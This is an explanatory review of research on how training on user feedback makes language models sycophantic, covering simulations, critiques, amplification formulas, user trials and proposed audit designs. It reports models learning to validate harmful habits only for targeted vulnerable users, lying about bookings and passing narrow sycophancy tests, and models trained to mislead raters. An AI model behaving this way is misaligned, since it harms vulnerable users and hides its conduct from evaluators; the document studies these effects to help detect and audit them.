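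Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also learn to target users by cues other than the word "gullible". In another version, with equal numbers of both groups, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit users who liked red. When the opening messages were identical and the model could tell users apart only from the rest of the conversation, it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

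A small example with invented numbers shows why this kind of targeting raises a model's average rating. Suppose 2% of users rate harmful validation at 0.9 and honest advice at 0.2, while the other 98% rate harmful validation at 0.3 and honest advice at 0.7.

| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.2 | 0.690 |
| Validation for everyone | 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.312 |
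| Validation only for the 2% | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.704 |

Validating everyone would greatly lower the average rating, but validating only the targeted users raises it by 0.014. Someone watching a dashboard could easily mistake that increase for noise. A large company could detect it with about 7,300 ratings for each version, if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, but it would probably welcome the higher average. With ten million users, the targeted policy would harm 200,000 people.

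The model also has to be fairly good at recognising its targets. If p is the probability that a user belongs to the vulnerable group, validation earns more than honesty when:

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) > 0.2p + 0.7(1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 36%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the model would need a cue 28 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest to reach that threshold. A single word will rarely be that informative, but a stored profile or a long conversation might be.

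The experiment's method of selecting training examples may have made the small group more influential. The published procedure keeps the top 6.25% of conversations, so if the 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples. Real feedback can have a similar bias. If 2% of users give a thumbs-up ten times as often as everyone else, they provide about 17% of all thumbs-up.

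### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong answer. The other checks whether the model's feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work. The toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences.

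Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded it, the scores were no different from the original model's. The tests contained nothing like the cues that triggered the harmful answers, such as a profile describing someone as dependent, so a model that behaves badly only in response to those cues will pass.

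The harmful habits did carry over to some other situations. For instance, the model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. The researchers concluded that the tests were too narrow to detect a real change in behaviour.

A language model reviewing conversations like those used in training often recognised open encouragement of harm in therapy chats, but missed much of the subtler steering in the booking and advice environments. Outsiders usually can't do even this check, because only the company has those conversations. The team's attempts to prevent the behaviour during training worked only partly and sometimes made it subtler.

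### Do simulated users prove anything?

The simulation's obvious weakness is that no person rated any of the answers. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful validation, then found that the model learned to provide it. They admit that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took harmful advice tended to have a good experience.

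They reply that the simulated users don't need to be typical. Real people sometimes want validation, rate an answer before its consequences appear, or can't see what the assistant did. Even if only a small minority gives such feedback, the 2% result suggests that a model can learn to identify them during training. Testing this by repeatedly retraining a model on feedback from real, vulnerable people would be expensive and probably unethical.

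The point about minorities is partly convincing. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will certainly reward advice that harms them, but it is less clear that a company's training would teach a model to single them out. The simulated users rated every answer consistently, whereas real users seldom rate anything and do so for many different reasons. The simulated training also rewarded only user approval, while Meta combined hearts with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

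A lack of data would probably not protect a large product, though. If users rated 0.6% of answers, as at Google, a service with ten million answers a day would receive about 1,200 ratings a day from a vulnerable 2% of users. Hundreds of examples were enough in *LLM Hypnosis*. The simulation is good evidence that models trained with ordinary methods can learn targeted manipulation when the feedback rewards it, but it doesn't show how often real feedback rewards manipulation.

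Williams and colleagues also cited an experiment with real people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval, then asked 35 paid readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. In one reading test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

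Carroll later co-wrote a critique of that study with Chandna and Fluri. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* examines the code for the reading task, which asks questions about long stories. The reward model never saw the stories, and the model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens, which in more than 85% of cases weren't enough to find the answer. The model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

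That is a serious problem for the reading result, but the critique has gaps too. The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human judgements. They blame the missing text for the misleading behaviour, but the behaviour did not return when they removed the text again and kept their other changes. Their results show that the original finding was fragile but don't isolate the cause. A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that cutting long texts is common practice and that real raters often lack time to check sources. In the same version, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if similar faults explained most of the effect in the programming task.

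The human study is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed when Williams and colleagues cited it. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They question how often ordinary training on paid annotators' judgements produces models that mislead people, and they consider users' feedback a different case.

### When training amplifies agreement

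Training can also make a model more sycophantic without changing or deceiving anyone, if raters already favour agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They considered prompts where the user holds a false belief and divided the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k·r) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the reward and k is the strength of the training, equal to 1/β in the KTO paper's notation. If p is the share of agreeing answers before training, the share changes by:

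p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

m₁ is the average of e^(k·r) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy on that prompt therefore increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the starting model never agrees with the false belief, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

When training is weak, the condition for sycophancy to rise is that agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 while correcting ones score 0.5. Training at strength k = 1 raises the share of agreeing answers to 29%, and k = 4 raises it to 65%. The same rater bias therefore causes a much larger change in behaviour when training is stronger.

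With stronger training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. If 5% of agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score 0, their mean is 0.15, compared with 0.5 for correcting answers. Sycophancy falls slightly under weak training (k = 0.1) but rises under stronger training (k = 1), because the exponential gives the few high-scoring flattering answers much more weight. A company that checked only average rewards would expect sycophancy to fall in both cases.

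The bias in the rewards comes from the people who compared the answers. For a Bradley–Terry reward model that can fit their choices exactly, agreement gets the higher mean reward when this quantity is positive:

B = average of log[ P / (1 − P) ]

P is the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correcting one, and the average covers all such pairs. The reward can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer with a probability of 60% in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, B is about −0.09, and the reward slightly favours correction.

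Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the mistake. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They also generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on these prompts and fell on the others. This supports the theory without relying on simulated users, although the answers the model was instructed to write may differ from those a model would give by itself.

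Like John Schulman, they suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They did not test this, but nearly every thumbs-up in a chat product comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

The analysis treats the raters' preferences as fixed. If talking to agreeable models made people favour agreement more, B would rise from one round of training to the next. Each new reward model would start with a larger bias, which training would also amplify.

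## Do conversations with a model change what users reward later?

Evidence for weaker claims is easy to mistake for evidence that talking to agreeable models makes people favour agreement more, so it helps to distinguish three claims.

| Claim | What it would look like | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Users like flattery now | People rate a supportive answer above a critical one | Strong |
| Contact with a model changes beliefs or habits | After talking to a chatbot, people feel surer that they were right, or ask it for advice more readily | Good for immediate effects, moderate for effects over several weeks |
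| Contact changes what people later reward | People used to flattery rate the same flattering answer higher than they otherwise would | Weak, and some ratings moved the other way |

A company could be certain that its users enjoy flattery and that flattery changes their minds without knowing whether its earlier models changed the ratings it collects today.

### Agreement earns higher ratings

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is the best-known study of flattering advice. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, and 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and the forum judged that they were.

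On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is best read as percentage points, because it matches the average across the three sets. On requests for advice, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%. They sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes, where the human rate was zero by design, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

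The rates for advice and harmful acts cover only answers that clearly took a side. For a typical model, that left 885 answers to the requests for advice and 1,432 to the harmful statements. A model that usually stayed neutral could therefore have a high rate if most of its other answers sided with the user. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the neutral answers in other ways. They tested the models between March and August 2025, and companies have since released newer ones.

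Three experiments involved 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of supportive answers 9% to 15% higher. In the live conversations, they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

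However, the experiments compared flattery with disapproval. In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues report that they instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would probably rather talk to the first. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, explaining that people often took neutral answers as approval.

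In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that supported the user's views, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

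### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

Ratings from a real product suggest the same thing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. A conversation has this potential if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, or if the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the model. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that strangers are following him, call someone's partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship.

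Researchers used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe ratings of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. The classifier came within one severity level of human reviewers more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, it could still have labelled many mild cases as moderate.

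To measure approval, they used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true of all three kinds of potential and consistent across topics, so differences between groups such as programmers and people seeking relationship advice don't fully explain it.

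The results differed when a conversation contained signs that harm had already occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. But approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings can therefore reflect harm users have noticed by the time they rate, but not a false belief they still hold.

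These ratings don't prove that users preferred the risky answers. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The higher approval could also reflect which users chose to rate.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to elicit one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness chose the best from larger and larger groups of them. If it had favoured disempowering answers, it would have chosen them more often as the groups grew. The share hardly changed, so this reward model neither amplified nor corrected the tendency seen in users' ratings, although the automated grader was inconsistent, which may have hidden a small effect.

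### What people take away from a conversation

A single conversation can change what people believe about their own behaviour. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to the supportive chatbot rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

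The researchers also told some participants that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the answer affected their judgement about equally in both cases, so people can distrust a source and still be influenced by it.

The experiments had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure. They also measured beliefs immediately after the answer, so they cannot show how long the change lasted.

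Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a supportive, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Participants normally prefer to discuss such matters with friends and family. This preference for people over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the supportive group than in the neutral group, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The supportive group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

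Several other feared effects did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, people with the supportive chatbot spent about as much time with others and felt about as well understood by them. They were no less humble about their opinions and no more likely to think themselves better than average.

Where participants wanted to take their problems shifted early, and the shift persisted. This suggests that they quickly decided the chatbot was pleasant to confide in, rather than growing steadily more attached to flattery. The question was also about the particular chatbot they had been using, so a different answer need not mean that their tastes had changed.

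Evidence from outside chat assistants suggests that contact with AI can alter judgement more generally. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025) found that people's biases can grow through repeated interaction with a biased system. This supports the idea of a loop, but becoming more biased about what is true is different from coming to prefer one kind of answer.

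### Why did risky conversations become more common?

Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in the rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June, although overall rates stayed below 10%. The increase might reflect preference drift, with users learning to want such conversations, but the researchers consider several explanations.

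| Explanation | What supports it | Why it remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Users brought new topics | The six topics with the most disempowerment potential became more common | Rates also rose within those topics, so the mix of topics cannot explain everything |
| Different people gave ratings | As models improve, fewer users may rate conversations just to complain about basic failures | The study did not follow individual users |
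| Users disclosed more | Signs of vulnerability rose substantially | Users may have been more troubled, or only more open about it |
| New models behaved differently | The sharp increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Rates rose over several months, and nobody assigned users to models at random |
| Users had longer exposure | People may confide more in an assistant they know well | The analysis did not separate newcomers from long-standing users |

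The trend could come from a change in which conversations users rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, and 300 of them, or 3%, have disempowerment potential. The model then gets better at coding, and users rate only half as many of the other conversations because they have less to complain about. The 300 risky conversations are now 5.8% of the 5,150 rated. The rate has almost doubled, although nobody's behaviour in those conversations has changed. A chart of the rate would look nearly the same if the number of ratings had stayed constant and the same users had begun to have twice as many risky conversations.

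Several of these changes probably happened together. A new model may attract users who want emotional support, and those users may confide in it more as they gain experience with it. Comparing Claude before and after June would combine the effects of the model, the change in users and their growing experience.

The rate of conversations with signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 and fell towards the end of the year. This pattern doesn't fit well with a simple effect of exposure, since existing users were still gaining experience, but it doesn't rule one out because new users keep joining and models keep changing.

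Preference drift would mean that the same people had become more likely to approve of disempowering answers. Longer exposure could have caused the rise without causing drift, since people might confide more in a familiar assistant and still rate the same answer as they did before. The study reports approval only for the whole period combined, so it cannot show whether drift occurred.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

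The most relevant evidence on drift comes from a trial that collected ratings from the same people for four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied whether people who use a friendly chatbot every day come to like it more, want it more, or both. "Liking" is the pleasure of an experience, and "wanting" is the urge to have it again. The two usually occur together, but people can want something without liking it, as when someone keeps checking a phone without enjoying it.

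The researchers modified Llama 3.1 with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. The trial used five strengths, from −1 to +1. Unlike a written instruction, a steering vector is hard to override by asking the chatbot to act differently. In tests over a wider range of strengths than the trial used, the model's sycophancy scores also rose steadily, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5.

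The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. Some discussed personal matters and others debated government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to a chatbot only once and, about a month later, answered more questions. The table compares the friendly versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

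| Measure | Average difference, friendly minus cold | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The friendly versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | The difference did not change significantly |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, and faster with friendlier versions |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, and faster with friendlier versions |
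| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 at the end, after adjusting for answers at the start | |

Users' engagement ratings for the friendly chatbot fell by 0.17 points per session, while those for the cold versions rose by 0.19. The gap therefore narrowed by 0.36 points per session, or nearly 7 points between the first session and the twentieth. If exposure to warmth simply made people reward it more, the gap should have widened. A company that compared the two styles on new users would overestimate how much experienced users preferred the friendly one.

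Meanwhile, the desire for AI company grew. People who had used friendly versions for a month were more interested in AI companionship than those who had used cold ones, but a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The researchers classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one. The evidence for this estimate is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.025 from a one-sided test.

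A month's exposure may therefore affect some feedback signals differently from others. Among long-standing users, a friendly model might lose some of its advantage in thumbs ratings, which are closer to liking, while appearing to gain in return visits, which are closer to wanting. But the trial paid participants to attend and asked about their intentions, so it did not measure how often they would have returned on their own.

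The researchers also let people say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time, and 44% did so. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. On average, the friendly versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Using a friendly chatbot for a month also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with using a cold one. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations did not affect how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Moderately friendly versions did best, and the most extreme ones put people off.

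Participants in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt increasingly understood by the supportive chatbot over three weeks, whereas feelings of understanding declined in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Both results can be correct because the trials used different chatbots and questions. Of the ratings collected after each session in the three-week trial, only feeling understood rose. Helpfulness ratings stayed higher for the supportive chatbot than for the others but did not rise. If people had been learning to reward flattery more, those ratings should have risen too.

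### Choosing between people and machines

Other researchers have measured preferences before and after people used a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, they asked participants which they would choose in future.

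Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally asked for a person. Because people were assigned at random, the conversation probably caused the change. This result is the clearest example in these studies of exposure changing a later choice.

The shift could reflect new information, though. Before the conversation, participants expected a person to offer more emotional support than an AI. Someone who expected cold replies from the AI and received kind ones has a good reason to choose differently next time, even if he wants the same support as before. His new preference is better informed. But someone who has come to need constant reassurance might make the same choice, so researchers cannot distinguish the two cases just by asking people whom they would choose.

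Participants rated AI support above human support only if they had originally asked for an AI. Users of a chat product have usually chosen it, so their approval is subject to a selection effect and may overstate how well the product would serve people who would rather talk to someone else.

The same team examined preferences in a longer trial by OpenAI and MIT. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The original analysis focused on outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, which don't show which answers users would reward.

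Shi and colleagues looked at whether participants would rather discuss personal issues with an AI or a person. Over 28 days, preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal, so ordinary use doesn't seem to be enough to cause the shift. All the participants talked to a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of conversation but cannot show how preferences would have changed without a chatbot.

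Even a before-and-after survey can be hard to interpret. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants rated how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from a chatbot. The question before the study was about chatbots in general, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, but the question afterwards was about the one they had used for the past five days. A higher score afterwards might mean that people had become more comfortable with chatbots, or only that they liked this one better than the chatbots they had imagined at the start.

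### How much drift would matter?

These trials show that exposure can change whom people want to talk to and how much they enjoy a chatbot, but they provide little evidence that exposure to flattery makes people rate it more highly. In both of the longer randomised trials, each participant used and rated only one style of chatbot, so the ratings don't show how participants would compare styles. Someone who has tired of a friendly chatbot may rate it lower but still prefer it to a cold one, while someone who has grown used to it might rate it the same as before but judge a replacement much more harshly. OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 update doesn't settle the question either, because many of the participants were probably already used to some flattery.

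The available trials could also have missed a change large enough to affect training. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is:

log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

Suppose also that the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and that all agreeing answers receive one reward and all correcting answers another. Reinforcement learning at strength k = 4 would raise the share of agreeing answers to 56%. If exposure to earlier models then raised the raters' preference for agreement from 60% to 65%, the reward difference would rise to 0.62, and the same training from the same starting model would raise the share of agreeing answers to 75%.

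A five-point change in raters' choices would thus add 19 points to the model's rate of agreement. A trial that asked each person to make one comparison would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point change. Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 people among four groups, and Kirk and colleagues had about 400 for each version of their chatbot. Asking each person to make many comparisons would reduce the number needed, but neither team reports showing the same pairs of answers to people with different histories. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to choose among three styles, but recruited them separately from the participants who had just spent three weeks with one of those styles.

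## How could an audit tell a shaped preference from an independent one?

An audit would have to compare how people with different histories rate the same answers, which the long chatbot trials did not do. A preference is shaped if the user would not hold it had he not used a particular model, and independent if he would hold it anyway. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without that experience, so an audit cannot label a single thumbs-up as shaped. It can estimate how much exposure changed a group's ratings if it has records of what each user experienced and a comparison group whose experience differed for reasons unrelated to taste.

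### What to store with each rating

The table gives an invented provenance record for one thumbs-up.

| Field | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Version 7, build of 3 March | Which model wrote the answer? |
| System prompt and personality | Standard prompt, revision 41; default personality | Did the company or the user ask for this tone? |
| Memory | On; the answer used two stored facts | Could earlier conversations have changed the answer? |
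| A/B group | Warm-tone test, group B, assigned at random on 10 January | Did chance or the user's own choice decide which version he got? |
| Prior exposure | 14 months; 310 conversations, 120 with warm versions; other assistants unknown | What was the user accustomed to? |
| Prompt writer and rater | The same person, an ordinary user | Did the rater judge an answer to his own question? |
| Delay before rating | 40 seconds | Could he have known how the advice turned out? |
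| Later processing | Names removed; label and answer unchanged | Does the record still contain what the user saw and meant? |
| Permission | Training: yes; research on exposure: yes | May the company use the rating, and link it to his history? |

The company should keep the same record for answers that nobody rated, because it needs them to estimate propensities.

Prior exposure is the hardest field to fill in. A count of conversations doesn't measure exposure to flattery, since someone with 300 conversations about spreadsheets may have received very little. The company would have to score a sample of each version's answers for flattery, with separate scores for different kinds of request, then combine the scores with the user's history.

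The field for later processing matters because researchers often rework conversations before training on them. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training a Llama model on ChatGPT's answers, so they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama write new replies to fit around them. In the resulting data, a user's complaint can follow an answer the user never saw. In another of their methods, a reward model scored 64 possible answers to a prompt using a summary of the user's earlier conversations. A user's history can therefore affect training even when the user has not rated the answer.

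### Why heavy users are a poor comparison

With such records, an auditor could compare the ratings of heavy users with those of newcomers. Heavy users could like flattery more even if the assistant hadn't taught them to, because people who already like it may be more likely to keep using the product. Suppose 1,000 people sign up for a flattering assistant, and half of them already like flattery. A year later, 60% of those who like it still use the product, compared with 30% of the others. That leaves 300 people who like flattery and 150 who don't, so the share who like it has risen from 50% to 67% even though no one's preference has changed.

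In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) explain that in online experiments at Microsoft, users with the most days of exposure are likely to be the most loyal, so a trend across days of exposure may reflect only loyalty.

A randomised trial has the same weakness if participants decide how much to use the product. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT that randomly assigned people to text or voice and to a type of conversation. The researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, but average daily use ranged from one minute to nearly 28. People who used it for longer were more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. The chatbot may have made them dependent, or people who were becoming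 dependent for other reasons may have used it more.

Following the same people over time removes some of these differences, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that users' goals can also shift over months as their lives and personalities change. The model may change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) asks whether the model or the judge has changed when users complain that an assistant has got worse. Most existing data can't answer this, because they come from a single moment, from systems that kept changing, or from people who knew which system they were judging.

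People are also inconsistent from one day to the next. Random inconsistency makes a person's later choices harder to predict, but no harder after a month than after a day. A real change in preferences makes old data steadily less useful. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looked for this difference by training models on people's answers from one session and testing them on later answers. For one group of participants, the models' errors increased significantly with time in three of four tests.

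An audit that finds a clear trend among users of a flattering model still needs to compare it directly with the trend among other users. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined how often people asked an assistant subjective personal questions over three weeks. Such questions became significantly more common among people with a sycophantic assistant (p = 0.03). They also became more common among people with a balanced one, but not significantly (p = 0.19). In a direct comparison, the two trends did not differ significantly (p = 0.99), so the results don't show that sycophancy caused the increase.

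### Giving random groups different histories

The best way to avoid these problems is to randomly assign users to different experiences. When a company releases a warmer model, it can keep a random 5% of users on the older one for three months. Both groups then live through the same season, news and product launches.

The older model will usually differ in more than warmth, though. It may make more mistakes, and users may react to those. A cleaner experiment would vary only the tone. Kirk and colleagues came fairly close with their steering vector, which kept most of the model's scores on standard benchmarks within 2% to 5% of the original across the range used in their trial. But sycophancy rose along with friendliness, so their design cannot separate the effects of the two.

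While the groups use different models, their everyday ratings cannot show whether their tastes have diverged, because they are rating different answers. Google had the same problem when studying how people learn to notice or ignore search advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe a solution called a post-period. After the groups have been treated differently for a long time, both get the same version, and any remaining difference in behaviour must come from their earlier experience.

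In a chat product, both groups could rate the same pairs of answers, one flattering and one plain. The company would have to turn memory off for the test, or the assistant might tailor its answers to each group's history. Fixed questions make the groups easier to compare, but the raters would be judging answers to questions they had not asked, and people may be more partial to flattery about their own plans. The company could also run a second test in which users ask their own questions and receive a flattering and a plain answer in random order.

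A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To watch changes as they happened, Google's team also gave the new version to a few randomly chosen users from the control group each day, for that day only. The team could compare them with people who had used the new version for months. Both groups saw the same version on the same day, so only their histories differed.

With this method, some of the difference may come from surprise. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on the Microsoft News home page that replaced a button linking to Outlook.com with one linking to the Mail app. The new button got 28% more clicks than the old one, but the gap shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers think that people kept clicking it, expecting to reach Outlook.com, until they learned that it had changed. People who suddenly meet a warm assistant may also react to the novelty, so a single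 day's ratings are a poor guide to what they would think after a week.

Google's long-term studies were reliable enough to guide changes to its products. After they found strong effects on smartphones, Google cut the ad load in its mobile interface by about half over two years. Clicking an ad is much simpler than judging advice, but the same study designs would work for an assistant.

### Finding raters with little exposure

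A company that has not set up random groups can look for people who have hardly used an assistant, but they are becoming rare. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up in September 2025 with people who had taken part in a November 2023 study of language models. The share who had never used a language model had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%, and the share who used one daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. If the few people who still avoid assistants rate flattery lower than heavy users do, the difference is worth investigating, but it is not an estimate of the effect of exposure because these people probably differ from everyone else in other ways.

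In the same study, participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence of stability, but it is a weak test of whether their ratings would have changed. Someone can sincerely want honest answers in both years and still give more thumbs-up to flattering ones in the second.

Users who have had little exposure to flattery are easier to find than users who have had little exposure to AI. People who have mainly used an assistant for code may have received little praise, and users whom the company randomly assigned to plain versions will have received less than others. The second group is much more useful because its members did not choose to be in it.

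### A worked example

Suppose a company recruits 2,000 willing users and randomly assigns half to a flattering assistant and half to a plain one for three months. Before and after this period, everyone rates comparable sets of flattering and plain answers without knowing which model wrote them. The company subtracts the approval rate for plain answers from the rate for flattering ones, so if people approve of 50% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones, the result is −10 points.

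| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to flattery | −10 | +10 | +20 |
| Control | −10 | −8 | +2 |

The estimated effect of exposure is the difference between the two changes, which is why economists call the method difference-in-differences:

(10 − (−10)) − (−8 − (−10)) = 20 − 2 = 18 points

The control group's 2 points represent what would have happened anyway, such as people getting used to the test. If each person rated one answer of each kind on each occasion, and the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9 to 27 points. More ratings per person would narrow the interval.

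The company should also look at the two approval rates separately. The exposed group could have reached +10 because its approval of flattering answers rose from 50% to 70%, or because its approval of plain answers fell from 60% to 40%. In the second case, users like flattery no more than before, but they like plain answers less. A successor that flattered less would then get worse ratings, and a company that tracked only approval of flattering answers would have missed the change.

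The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if they had used the same assistant. Random assignment makes this plausible. The assumption would be much less plausible if the company had compared people who chose a friendly personality setting with people who didn't, because those who chose it may already have been growing fonder of that style.

The control group also needs to have received less flattery than the exposed group, and the smaller the gap, the smaller the measured effect. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, about a third of the participants used other general assistants more than a few times a week. Suppose the control group received a third as much flattery as the exposed group, all from rival products, and that the effect is proportional to exposure. The 18-point difference would then reflect only two thirds of the exposed group's exposure,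 and the full effect would be 27 points.

The timing of the final test also affects the result. Shi and colleagues warn that a preference people report immediately after talking to an AI may reflect the recent conversation rather than a lasting change. Testing people a few days after their final session, and again a month later, would show how much of the 18 points remains.

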